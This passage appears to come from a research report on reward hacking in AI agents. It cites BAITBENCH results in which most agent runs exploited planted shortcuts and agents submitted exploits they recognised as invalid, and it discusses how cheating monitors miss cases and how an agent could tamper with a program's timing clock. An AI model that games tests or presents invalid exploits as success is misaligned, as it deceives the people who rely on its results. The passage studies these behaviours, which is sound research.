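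A second test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), put known shortcuts into machine-learning tasks that use synthetic tables of data, then ran seven leading agents on them. Judges classed 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. Prompting the agents to pay attention to whether their results were valid lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. These rates apply to tasks where a shortcut is available, and most real tasks may offer none, or one that is harder to find.

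The definition of cheating is why neither test measures conflation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs similar evaluations, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automatic monitor labels each run, and because it can miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

An agent can treat a means as an end without breaking any rule. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a program, and it measures the program repeatedly but never changes a line. It has achieved nothing, but a monitor for cheating would not flag it, because it has worked honestly. It would have cheated if it had tampered with the clock that times the program. Cheating usually means skipping the steps to reach something that counts as success, whereas an agent that conflates means and ends stays busy with the steps. A model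 could therefore have a low rate of cheating and a high rate of conflation, or the reverse.

Even when an agent cheats, the test does not show which reward led to this, and developers seldom publish what they rewarded in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares related models, which can link exploits to reinforcement learning as a whole. To link exploits to rewards for intermediate steps, researchers would need to compare two models whose training differed only in those rewards, and to count unfinished tasks as well as those completed by cheating.

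### Which questions have an answer

Shaping is common wherever someone has counted it. Two-thirds of the driving papers used it, and almost everyone in the study by Booth and colleagues used it when they didn't need to. Both figures include penalties, so the proportion of rewards given for a means is uncertain and probably lower. No comparable audit exists for language models.

There is no figure for how often an agent trained on such a reward goes on to neglect the goal. The 53 percent of designs found faulty in the grid task and the five of nine proxies found harmful both include several kinds of fault. To estimate the rate properly, researchers would have to start with reward functions as designers first write them, before any tuning, and train agents on each with and without the rewards for intermediate steps. They would also have to state which algorithms and environments the estimate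 covered, because the same reward function can be harmless in one and very harmful in another.

The share of all reward hacking that comes from conflation is also unknown. In the catalogue, at least 19 of the 29 well-known cases have some other cause, even if every borderline case is counted as conflation.
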